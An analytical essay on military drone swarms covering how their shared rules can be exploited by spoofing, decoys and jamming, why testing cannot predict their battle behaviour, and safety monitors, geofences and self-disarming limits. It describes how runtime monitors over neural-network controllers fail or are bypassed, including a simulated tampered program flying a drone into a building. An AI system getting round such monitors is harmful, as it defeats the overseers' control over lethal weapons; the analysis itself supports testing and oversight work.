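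A false member could do more. Suppose ten drones follow the Vicsek rule without noise, all within range of one another and all flying north. An enemy captures an eleventh drone, or imitates its signals, so that the others receive a heading of due east from it at every step. The average heading shifts by only about 6° in the first step. But the ten drones adopt the new heading and average again, while the false heading stays due east, so they keep turning. They have turned 49° after ten steps and 74° after twenty. Twenty steps take ten seconds at two steps a second, the rate at which Verdoucq and colleagues sent commands.

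The owner could program his drones to ignore any neighbour whose heading differs greatly from the rest. This would stop the crude version of the trick, but the drones would also ignore a legitimate drone that was the first to detect a missile and turned sharply to avoid it.

Decoys are another form of behavioural exploitation, aimed at the rules a whole swarm shares for choosing targets. Clark and colleagues simulated pursuers that gave priority to whichever target had travelled furthest from its starting point and sent the nearest free drone after it. An enemy who worked this out could include cheap, fast decoys in an attack. If 24 decoys outran the real attackers, they would occupy all 24 pursuers until the pursuers had destroyed some of them.

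Breaking the links between drones can be worse than destroying drones, because a drone that has gone silent looks the same to its neighbours as one that has crashed. Suppose 20 drones are attacking ten targets, with two drones assigned to each, and jamming splits the swarm into two halves of five complete pairs. Each half treats the other ten drones as lost and, as designed, redistributes all ten targets among its own drones. Every target still has two drones assigned to it, but they now come from different halves, which can't coordinate. If one half then receives an order to spare a target because civilians have arrived, the other half will still attack it. Wood and colleagues identify the behaviour of armed drones that have lost contact with their swarm or its leader as a central concern.

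### Is emergence just unfamiliar engineering?

A sceptic could reply that emergent behaviour can be quite predictable once someone has studied it. Engineers once found other complicated machines surprising too, and learned to design around the surprises. The work by Clark and colleagues supports this view, since a few lines of algebra summarised battles whose outcome nobody could have guessed from the rules.

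The sceptic can also point out that armed forces rarely want drones to invent their own tactics. In *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability*, Giles (2018) designed swarms from the top down, dividing a mission into phases, then tactics, then "plays", and finally the algorithms that individual drones run. OFFSET, a Pentagon research project for swarms of up to 250 robots, also kept its tactics in a playbook. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose work at RAND did much to popularise military swarming, thought somebody must keep an overall view of the battle, which they called "topsight".

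Manufacturers have a reason to make coordination sound more lifelike than it is. The Israeli company Elbit says its Legion-X swarm, which Israel used in 2021 to search for targets in its fight with Hamas, has "adaptive, complex, collective behaviours". Hälterlein advises against taking such claims at face value. Wood and colleagues want people to name the system they mean instead of arguing about "AI" in general, and the same advice would improve arguments about swarms.

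The objection refutes the idea that every swarm is unpredictable by nature. Hälterlein comes close to that idea when he argues that neither human supervision nor advance programming can eliminate the risk of failure in an autonomous swarm. That is true, but it is also true of a single missile, and it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

Planning from the top reduces the risk, but the drones still interact with one another. Giles herself says that swarms have emergent behaviour and are a significant challenge to design, and her model of a battle between two swarms produced a case of potentially undesired behaviour. The drones also need local rules for carrying on when jamming cuts them off from the planner.

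## Why can testing not settle how a swarm will behave in battle?

An army can take its swarm to a test range and use a jammer to cut the drones off from their planner to see what they do. It is hard to infer from one such flight what the swarm will do in a war, for four reasons. A swarm can get into far too many situations to test them all. The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a practical number of trials. Software and tactics change after the tests. The enemy's real systems are never on the range.

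The Pentagon accepts much of this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) tells test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components".

### Too many situations

Suppose a drone can be in any of ten states, such as searching, attacking, turning back or waiting for orders. Two drones have 10 × 10 = 100 joint states, three have 1,000, and a hundred have 10¹⁰⁰. A computer that had checked a trillion joint states every second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10²⁹ of them, a negligible share.

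The number exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many joint states are alike. If the drones are interchangeable and only the number in each state matters, a hundred drones have about 4.3 trillion distinct arrangements, which a computer could check in about seven weeks at a million a second. But that count leaves out which drones are near one another, and this matters because a drone in a swarm acts on what its neighbours do.

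Autonomous systems will generally not meet all the requirements for inferring performance from a small number of tests. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018) explain when a few tests are enough, using the example of a new car tyre, which nobody drives over every combination of surface, temperature and rain. Both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. Statisticians can test a few well-chosen combinations and infer the rest if they know which conditions matter, those conditions are few, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and they know in advance where it may change suddenly.

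In the simulated swarm battles of Clark and colleagues, the defence collapsed below a critical weapon range. A tester who sampled a few ranges and drew a smooth curve through the results could easily have missed that threshold. Aircraft testers know from physics that handling can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they take special care there. But the Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that, for most learned software, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur. Standard test designs therefore tend to make such software look more predictable than it is.

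Random sampling doesn't need a smooth curve, but to estimate how often a swarm will fail in a war, testers have to sample conditions in the proportions the war will bring. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, think those proportions are likely to be unknown even without an enemy. If dust storms affect 1 per cent of test flights and 20 per cent of flights in a campaign, a fault that appears only in dust will be 20 times as common in the campaign as in the tests.

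A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and teammates could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways for one autonomous system. The Pentagon's agreement with IDA is not quite independent confirmation, because IDA staff members Jordan and Sparrow presented the February guidebook in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025).

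### Failures too rare to count

Suppose testers could reproduce wartime conditions exactly, and the swarm flew n times without a dangerous failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one that satisfies:

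(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and it falls slowly:

| Clean flights | Upper bound on failure rate | Time needed at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |
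| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 820 years |

A flight by 50 drones counts as one test, not 50, because the drones share software and react to one another. Testing one-way attack drones is even more expensive, since each full trial destroys the drone. Showing that their failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would use up about as many drones as the Pentagon ordered after the first round of its Drone Dominance Program. A single failure raises the number of flights needed to about 47,000. If engineers then fix the fault, they have changed the system and, strictly speaking, must start the count again.

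Armed forces certify some weapons as safer than this. Sparrow and colleagues note that systems containing explosives enter service after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, although nobody could run enough trials to confirm it. Engineers build the case from many kinds of evidence. For example, suppose a warhead has two safety locks, each of which fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both locks fail together once in a million times. Confirming this by testing the whole warhead would take three million trials, but testing the locks separately takes about 3,000 trials per lock, or 6,000 in all.

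Testing two safeguards separately does not show how reliable they are together if both can fail for the same reason. A second drone running the same target-recognition software is therefore a poor check on the first.

Some of what testers must show is also new. Tate and Sparrow point out that a rifle's safety certificate covers the risk that it will explode in the user's face, but not the risk that the user will aim it at a civilian. Armies deal with the second risk through selection and training, and don't try to prove that an infantryman will never aim at a civilian. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so testers may have to provide convincing evidence about how it will select them.

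### Evidence that goes out of date

Even 30,000 flights without a failure are evidence only about the software version that flew. If the maker updates the software every month and the test range can handle ten flights a day, each version gets about 300 flights. Even if none of those flights fails, testers can't conclude that the failure rate is much below 1 per cent.

Earlier test flights can still be useful after an update. A new radio driver, for example, probably doesn't affect target recognition. But testers need a reason to believe an update left a function unchanged, and it is harder to find one when engineers have retrained a neural network, because retraining can alter weights throughout it.

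The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes the tension worse by requiring makers to demonstrate, before a weapon enters service, that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The requirement is sensible, but quickly corrected software reaches the field with less testing than the version it replaces. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes the general problem that armed forces can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it.

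Test evidence also goes out of date when nobody changes the software. Engineers call it "drift" when a system performs worse because the world has changed, such as when it is given a new mission or an enemy responds to its tactics. An enemy looks for changes that will make the system perform worse, whereas changes in the weather are as likely to help as to harm.

### The missing opponent

Suppose a swarm attacks its own side's vehicles whenever two decoys approach it from opposite directions within the same second, and decoys happen to do this on one test flight in 100,000. The swarm has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30,000 test flights without revealing the fault. If it did, the testers could correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 on the range, but an enemy who discovered the fault could trigger it on every flight.

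Range staff can imitate an enemy with red teams, groups whose job is to make the system fail. But a red team can try only the tricks it thinks of, and it has no copy of an enemy swarm's software.

### Simulated swarms and real ones

Simulation is the obvious way to test a system in so many situations. In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense envisages fast simulations that examine a system's behaviour in trillions of scenarios, enough in principle to match its estimate of the number of possible combinations. The results are only as reliable as the simulator, and researchers have measured how accurate swarm simulators are.

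Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 control programs from earlier studies. Researchers had designed each program with the help of a simulator and then run it on small ground robots. Ligot and Birattari scored the simulator's predictions as follows:

error = ((predicted performance − real performance) ÷ real performance)²

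The simulator's median error was equivalent to predicting that the swarm would collect 20 objects when the real robots collected 10. For programs that people had designed, the median error was only about 28 per cent. For neural networks, the simulator typically predicted about six times the real performance.

The simulator was also a poor guide for choosing between programs. In 43,520 comparisons of two programs, the one that did better in simulation also did better on real robots only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The choice was hard because many of the programs came from the same family of design methods and performed similarly. Even so, choosing by simulation lost 26 per cent of the better program's performance on average.

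The gap between simulated and real performance came mainly from overfitting. A program that has practised in one simulator comes to rely on details that exist only there. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods*, a study of neural-network controllers for swarms, included a program that made the robots wander at random. The program's designers had not tuned it in the simulator, and its results there were reasonably close to what the real robots did, so the gap was not mainly due to a crude simulator.

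This suggests an easy precaution, which is to test a program in a different simulator from the one its designers used. When Ligot and Birattari did so, the median error fell from 1.0 to 0.26. But tests in the second simulator identified the better of two programs only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

Simulators can also make wrong predictions because they leave out something mundane. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots had a built-in protection layer that made them slow down and turn away from one another at a greater distance than the simulated ones. Apparently for this reason, the real robots did better in one task than the simulation had predicted.

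These were laboratory robots. A weapon's makers can spend far more on their simulator, but they would still have to check it against real flights. Testers most need a simulator for conditions in which they have no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly, but the February guidebook warns that standard methods can't validate one for those conditions.

### Looking for trouble

Testers can learn more from a limited number of runs by using each result to choose the next test. Suppose a simulated swarm holds together below a certain level of jamming and scatters above it, and testers want to find that level to one part in a million. Trying every setting would take up to a million runs. Starting in the middle and halving the remaining range after each run would take about 20. Chance variation between runs would raise that number, but the search would still take far fewer runs than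 trying every setting. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial searches of this general kind to find failures that lie between the points of a standard test plan.

Halving relies on each run showing in which direction the failure lies, so it doesn't help find a failure with no near misses around it. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because a better search might find a failure, as happened each time KataGo's defenders thought they had repaired their Go program.

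Analysts can look for failures without running the system. In one method, which builds on Leveson's view of accidents, they list the commands that each person or program can give and ask what would happen if a command came too early, too late, for too long or not at all. The September guidebook describes a team that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety processes but before flight tests began. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One issue was that the manoeuvre meant to hand control safely back to a human might not have been safe.

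### Proof for a simplified swarm

A mathematical proof can cover every state, including states nobody has tried. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is turning. For a swarm, an engineer might want to prove that no two drones ever come within 5 metres of each other.

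Imagine simplified drones that fly no faster than 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and report their positions every 0.2 seconds. They start far apart, and each drone stops for good as soon as it learns that another is within R metres. Two drones flying head-on can close by 2 × 10 × 0.2 = 4 metres between reports. Each then needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, or 20 metres for the pair. The smallest safe value is therefore:

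R = 5 + 4 + 20 = 29 metres

The argument applies to each pair separately, so it holds for two drones or 200, and the number of joint states no longer matters.

The proof holds only for the drones in the model. If one report fails to arrive, the pair can close by another 4 metres, and the guaranteed separation falls from 5 metres to 1. If two in a row fail to arrive, the drones can collide. The proof also does not guarantee that the drones will complete their mission, since drones that have stopped for one another may hover until their batteries run out.

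Haugh and colleagues warn that formal methods can handle only systems of limited size and can't establish every property an owner might want, and that any change to the system may invalidate the proof. The February guidebook cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a neural network with 10,000 neurons, the network's simple units. That network is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Better tools can raise the limit, but somebody still has to state the property mathematically, and it is hard to turn "do not attack ambulances" into a formula about the pixels in a camera image.

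### Flying in stages

Flight tests can show whether the assumptions behind a model hold. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Combs (2019) modelled a swarming program, ran the flight software in simulation, and then flew it on three drones. Two days of flying produced 13 sets of data. The distances between the drones differed from the ideal by an average of 5.61 metres, and the drones violated their separation limits less than 6.39 per cent of the time. In the best cases, the figures were 0.27 metres and 0.43 per cent.

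The drones exchanged updates five times a second, and on average 4.94 per cent of the data packets failed to arrive. If the losses were independent, each link would lose two packets in a row about every minute and a half. In the simplified swarm, the guarantee against collisions would not hold during any such gap. An engineer who knew this could choose a larger R, so there is good reason to fly the drones as well as analyse them.

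Combs's flights were enough to measure how well the drones kept their distance, which they did constantly, but they give little information about rare events. Successive moments in one flight aren't independent, so the 13 data sets count as 13 trials at most. Even 13 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in five.

Success with three drones also does not automatically carry over to a larger group. Three drones form three pairs that could collide, while 50 form 1,225. By 2016, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School had launched, flown and landed 50 drones together, as *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) reports. Testers can also enlarge a swarm with simulated aircraft. *DARPA Successfully Tests UAV Swarming Technologies* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2019) describes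 a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which six real drones flew alongside as many as 14 virtual aircraft. The real drones completed their missions even without communications or satellite navigation.

The best-known flight test of software trained by machine learning to fly a fighter used a single aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force had modified for software control. Before that test, in 2020, a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights that DARPA organised. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, and the program relied on head-on gun attacks, which pilots' training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

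Three years after that contest, in September 2023, software flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

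Over 21 test flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Staged testing is meant to allow such corrections between flights, but the changes mean that the 21 flights did not test one fixed program. Even 21 clean flights of a fixed program would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 13 per cent. The opponent was also a colleague flying under agreed safety rules.

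In May 2024 the air force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while software flew it. The air force chose several ordinary F-16s for further autonomy tests in its Venom project. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant for combat between several aircraft too far apart to see one another. Adding aircraft further increases the number of possible combinations of their states.

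Official test procedures have been slower to develop. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which testers try out a complete weapon under realistic conditions, but it expressly excludes reinforcement learning until procedures for testing it mature.

Testing can continue once a weapon is in service. The September guidebook recommends logging data, collecting users' reports and continuing to use red teams. A large war allows tens of thousands of trials against the real enemy, but only after the army has accepted the risk. A one-way drone also destroys its records on impact unless it transmits them first. Engineers can sometimes detect drift early by comparing current sensor data with the training data. According to the February guidebook, this may require instruments that no single mission needs, and a designer trying to save weight has a reason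 to leave them out.

### A smaller test office

The Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee this work. Its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress requires, oversees realistic tests of major weapons. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

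In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to the troops quickly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. According to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*, the same order ended the office's contractor support. Most of the savings would presumably come from that, since removing 48 posts could not save so much.

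A serious argument for moving faster is that drone designs change within months, so a careful report on last year's version may describe a weapon that nobody uses any more. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* accepts that traditional testing suits hardware that stays the same and works poorly with continuous updates, but it proposes combining more automated testing with independent oversight.

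Critics doubted both the savings and the motive. The Stimson Center expected fielding faulty weapons to cost more than the cuts would save. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported that two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the reduction "dangerous". *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited sources who said the order was prompted in part by the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield.

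Later evidence favours the critics. In July 2026 a government watchdog found that staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports the following month.

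A larger office could have helped ensure that the people using a weapon knew about the faults testers had found, unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq. But it could not have established for certain how a swarm would behave in battle.

### What a test report can promise

Suppose version 4.2 of a swarm's software keeps 20 drones inside their assigned area on all 300 test flights in moderate jamming. The testers can reasonably claim that, under those conditions, the swarm leaves the area on no more than about one flight in 100. They can also show that one version does better than another on the same tasks, or that performance starts to fall when a fifth of the messages are lost. With a proof, they can add a guarantee that holds for any number of drones, as long as the radios and brakes work as the model assumes.

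Testers can't promise that the swarm will never attack a civilian vehicle, because no number of test flights without such an attack could prove it. They also can't establish that the failure rate in a war would be below 1 in 10,000 when nobody has seen the enemy's tactics, or predict whether a clash with the enemy's swarm would die down or escalate.

The test conditions therefore matter as much as the result. A commander who is told only that the swarm passed can't recognise that he is relying on guesswork when he sends out 60 drones under heavy jamming. He also needs to know that the 300 flights involved 20 drones and moderate jamming.

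## Which technical limits can contain a weapon that cannot be fully predicted?

A commander who can't foresee everything a swarm will do can still rule some things out. A drone that carries two missiles can't make three missile attacks, and one with fuel for ten minutes can't reach a town an hour's flight away. Both limits hold no matter how the software chooses targets. Engineers can therefore try to limit the worst a weapon can do, which is often much easier than predicting what it will do.

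### A simple guard for a complex controller

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. During the third call an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

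Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller when it nears a forbidden condition. The controller that day was an unconscious human, but it could equally be a neural network. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
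2. The monitor calculates whether the vehicle could still get back to safety after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, a backup takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance, such as braking or levelling the wings.

The situations from which the vehicle can still stay out of trouble make up the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes can save it, so it is already outside the safe set. For a car that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, the margin of safety is:

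h = distance to the wall − speed² ÷ (2 × 5)

At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 50 metres away, h is 10 and the monitor does not need to intervene. If it is 30 metres away, h is −10 and the car can no longer stop in time. The monitor must act while h is still above zero, and early enough to allow for its own delay, since a delay of a fifth of a second uses up 4 metres.

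The monitor can work without anyone understanding the controller. Checking the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the check each time they update the controller, which avoids much of the problem of test evidence going out of date.

However, the guarantee applies to a model of the vehicle, and it fails if the real vehicle behaves too differently from the model. If a wet road halves the braking power, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 40 metres will act too late.

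### Slowing down near the edge

A monitor that waits until the last moment and then seizes control makes for a rough ride. A control barrier function, whose basic theory *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out, allows a smoother correction. In plain words, the closer a system is to the edge of its safe set, the more slowly it may approach that edge. If h is the margin, positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, the condition is:

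dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Suppose α is 0.5 per second and a drone is 20 metres from a fence, meaning a boundary on a digital map. It may approach at up to 10 metres per second. At 2 metres it may approach at only 1 metre per second, and at the fence it may not approach at all. If the controller demands 15 metres per second when the drone is 20 metres away, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted speed, which is 10. (This assumes a drone that can change speed at once. For a heavier one, h has to include the braking distance, as it did for the car.)

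Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version of this on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software had flown in dogfights a year earlier. This time a human flew and the software enforced the limits. The pilot deliberately tried to breach a virtual fence, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and limits on g-force. Near a limit, the system blended his commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gave the backup more weight as the aircraft got closer to the limit.

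The team flew 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, and the fence and altitude limits held at all of them. The g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the jet's controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. A wider margin would prevent this, but engineers can allow only for errors whose size they can estimate.

A fast aircraft can't stop at a fence, so it also needs a lot of room to turn. The radius of a level turn is speed² ÷ (9.8 × the tangent of the bank angle). At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so the monitor has to start the turn at least that far from a fence straight ahead.

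### Guarding several aircraft at once

Each pair of drones in a swarm adds a collision-avoidance limit. In *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that n drones form n(n − 1)/2 pairs but have only 3n controls, because each drone can adjust only its acceleration, pitch and yaw. Seven drones have 21 pairs and 21 controls, while fifty have 1,225 pairs and 150 controls. When pairs outnumber controls, the limits are more likely to contradict one another. For example, a drone may have neighbours closing in from both sides and no command that keeps it clear of both.

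Their method steers drones away from such conflicts. When 150 simulated drones flew at one another in two groups, 95.6 per cent arrived without a collision, compared with 89.1 per cent under an older filter, though about seven drones per trial still failed to do so. The researchers also flew groups of four, six and eight small drones without collisions, using motion-capture cameras to track their positions.

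All those drones were trying to avoid one another. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) adds enemies to a simulation of eight aircraft crossing the same space. Its filter estimates the shortest time in which another aircraft could hit if it were trying to. Without enemies, there were 0.012 collisions per 100 seconds. With three pursuers whose top speed was one and a half times that of the aircraft they were trying to ram, the rate rose to 2.54, compared with 6.69 without the filter. The filter prevented most collisions but was far from guaranteeing that none would happen.

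Some rules apply to the swarm as a whole. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) warns that several vehicles can jointly break a rule without any single vehicle's monitor being able to detect it. For example, if no more than three drones may enter a valley, a fourth can break the rule while staying within its own speed, altitude and area limits.

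A monitor must also be able to enforce its veto. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle defending a coast, and tampered with one drone's control program so that it ignored the monitor and flew the drone at a building. The drone hit the building in all ten runs when that program was left to apply the veto, but stopped about six metres short in all ten when a separate gate stood between the program and the autopilot. Uncrewed Systems Technology likewise says that an autopilot must be able to bypass an AI mission computer that develops a problem.

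In the same simulation, a software flaw sent both drones after one intruder, and they had an unplanned collision even though their monitors were running. Each drone's proximity sensor covered only the area straight ahead, but the drones approached each other from above, below and the side.

In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose putting a monitor on separate hardware in every drone of a search-and-rescue swarm. They calculate that this could keep uncontrolled crashes below one per 10 million flight hours if the monitor caught more than 99.91 per cent of flight-critical faults. They have not yet built or flown it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested its filter in simulation, guarding a neural network that was flying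 a model of the X-62A.

Flight evidence is scarce partly because deliberate near-collisions are dangerous. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), cost, schedules and safety restrict developmental flight tests to a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. The evidence so far is:

| Limit | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Automatic recovery from a dive | In service on F-16s since 2014 |
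| Fence, altitude and g-force limits on one aircraft | Flown on one F-16 in 2024 |
| Fence and collision limits on a neural-network pilot | Simulation |
| Collision limits among cooperating drones | Flown with up to eight, simulated with up to 150 |
| Collision limits against faster pursuers | Simulation |
| Separate gate against a tampered control program | Simulation |
| Isolated monitor on every drone in a swarm | Paper design |

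### Limits on area, time, targets and ammunition

A weapon can fly perfectly, stay inside its fence and still attack the wrong people. Other limits reduce its damage potential, each in a different way. In the earlier example, 500 drones with the same flaw, each carrying eight missiles and firing every 10 seconds, could make up to 4,000 wrong attacks:

| Limit | What it reduces | Effect on the example |
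|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | Attacks each drone can make | Two missiles instead of eight cut the total to 1,000 |
| Number of attacks | The same, but through software | A stop after two attacks also gives 1,000, if the software works |
| Time | How long a fault can continue | None unless the limit is under 80 seconds, when the missiles run out |
| Area | Wrong targets within reach | Depends on how many are inside |
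| Target type | Kinds of object at risk | Depends on what the software can mistake for a target |

The time limit looks useless here only because these drones fire so quickly. It can still help with a Harpy, which attacks once, because a shorter flight gives the surroundings less time to change.

Halving the radius of a circular search area cuts the area to a quarter. If 40 buses are spread evenly over the larger circle, about ten are in the smaller one. That lowers the chance of a mistake, but a single faulty drone could still fire all eight missiles at buses.

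A fence also depends on the drone calculating its own position correctly. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that put the drone's calculated position 3 kilometres west of its real one, the monitor will enforce a fence 3 kilometres too far east and register no violation. Inertial navigation, which works out position from the drone's own movements, is immune to false radio signals, but its errors grow with time. Limiting fuel provides a cruder fence. In still air, a drone that flies at 50 metres per second and has fuel for ten minutes can't get more than 30 kilometres from its launch point, even if its calculated position is wrong.

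Limits on target type are the hardest to enforce. A monitor that keeps a weapon inside a boundary needs the weapon's position and a map, but one that forbids attacks on ambulances has to recognise ambulances, which takes software about as complex as the software it monitors. A simple sensor can enforce a target limit better, because a seeker that responds only to radar signals will not home in on a bus that emits none.

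Recent drones show why a limit on area needs to be combined with other limits. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target relied on a map drawn by a human. Humans also chose the area for the Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, but that limit did not protect the people there. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026), citing The New York Times, states that operators programmed the drone to fly towards the area and that its AI reportedly picked the object to attack.

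Much tighter limits are possible. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes an American demonstration in which an operator marked five points on the camera image of a tank and pressed a button, and five drones with chalk charges flew the last 200 metres by themselves. The software was limited to one target, a short distance and one charge per drone. These drones were not autonomous weapons, because a person had selected the target.

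An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them. He can park launchers just outside the fence, switch off his radars until the drones run out of fuel, or send cheap decoys to use up their permitted attacks. The owner can make this harder by keeping the limits secret and varying them at random. For instance, if the authorised flight time is 90 minutes, the owner could give each drone a random limit between 60 and 90 minutes. The enemy then can't tell when it is safe to switch his radars back on, and the 90-minute maximum still protects bystanders.

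### Weapons that disarm themselves

The rules on landmines provide a precedent for a numerical time limit. Amended Protocol II of the CCW, adopted in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90 per cent of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, usually because a component it needs to work, such as a battery, permanently runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

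Up to 1,000 of 10,000 such mines could therefore remain after 30 days, but no more than ten could still work after 120 days. If self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of mines and the backup fails independently, the backup may fail in at most one in 100 of the mines that remain.

If the two mechanisms fail independently, engineers can test them separately, as with the warhead's safety locks. That takes about 30 failure-free trials of one and 300 of the other, compared with about 3,000 of the complete mine.

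Another advantage of a battery that runs down is that it needs no clock. When Borghoff and colleagues froze their monitor's clock in a bench test, the monitor kept accepting readings from sensors that had stopped working. When they held the clock at zero, the monitor blocked every command and grounded a healthy drone. An enemy who could interfere with the clock might therefore extend a software time limit or disable the weapon.

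The mine precedent fits a drone that lands and waits for a target, or one that crashes with a live warhead. It fits a drone in flight less well, because most of the danger comes in the first minutes or hours. The standard does not prevent early harm, since even a mine that meets it can kill a farmer on its third day.

### When the link fails

Operators can try to recall a weapon that misbehaves, but a jammer can block the order. Engineers can instead make permission to attack expire unless the operator renews it. Suppose a drone may attack only within two minutes of its operator's last message. If the link fails, the drone disarms itself when that time runs out, so jamming cannot prolong a mistaken attack further.

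Borghoff and colleagues simulated a system in which evidence of a threat expired after ten seconds unless the sensors renewed it. The interception went ahead in all 20 runs when approval took ten seconds. When approval took 20 seconds, the evidence had expired and the system did nothing in all 20 runs.

Giacomossi and colleagues would have a drone return to base when it loses its link and land when satellite navigation becomes unreliable. These rules are sensible for search and rescue, but in war an enemy who knew them could exploit them with a jammer. He could jam the link to send a whole swarm home and ambush it on the way, or jam satellite navigation to make it land in his own territory and capture the drones.

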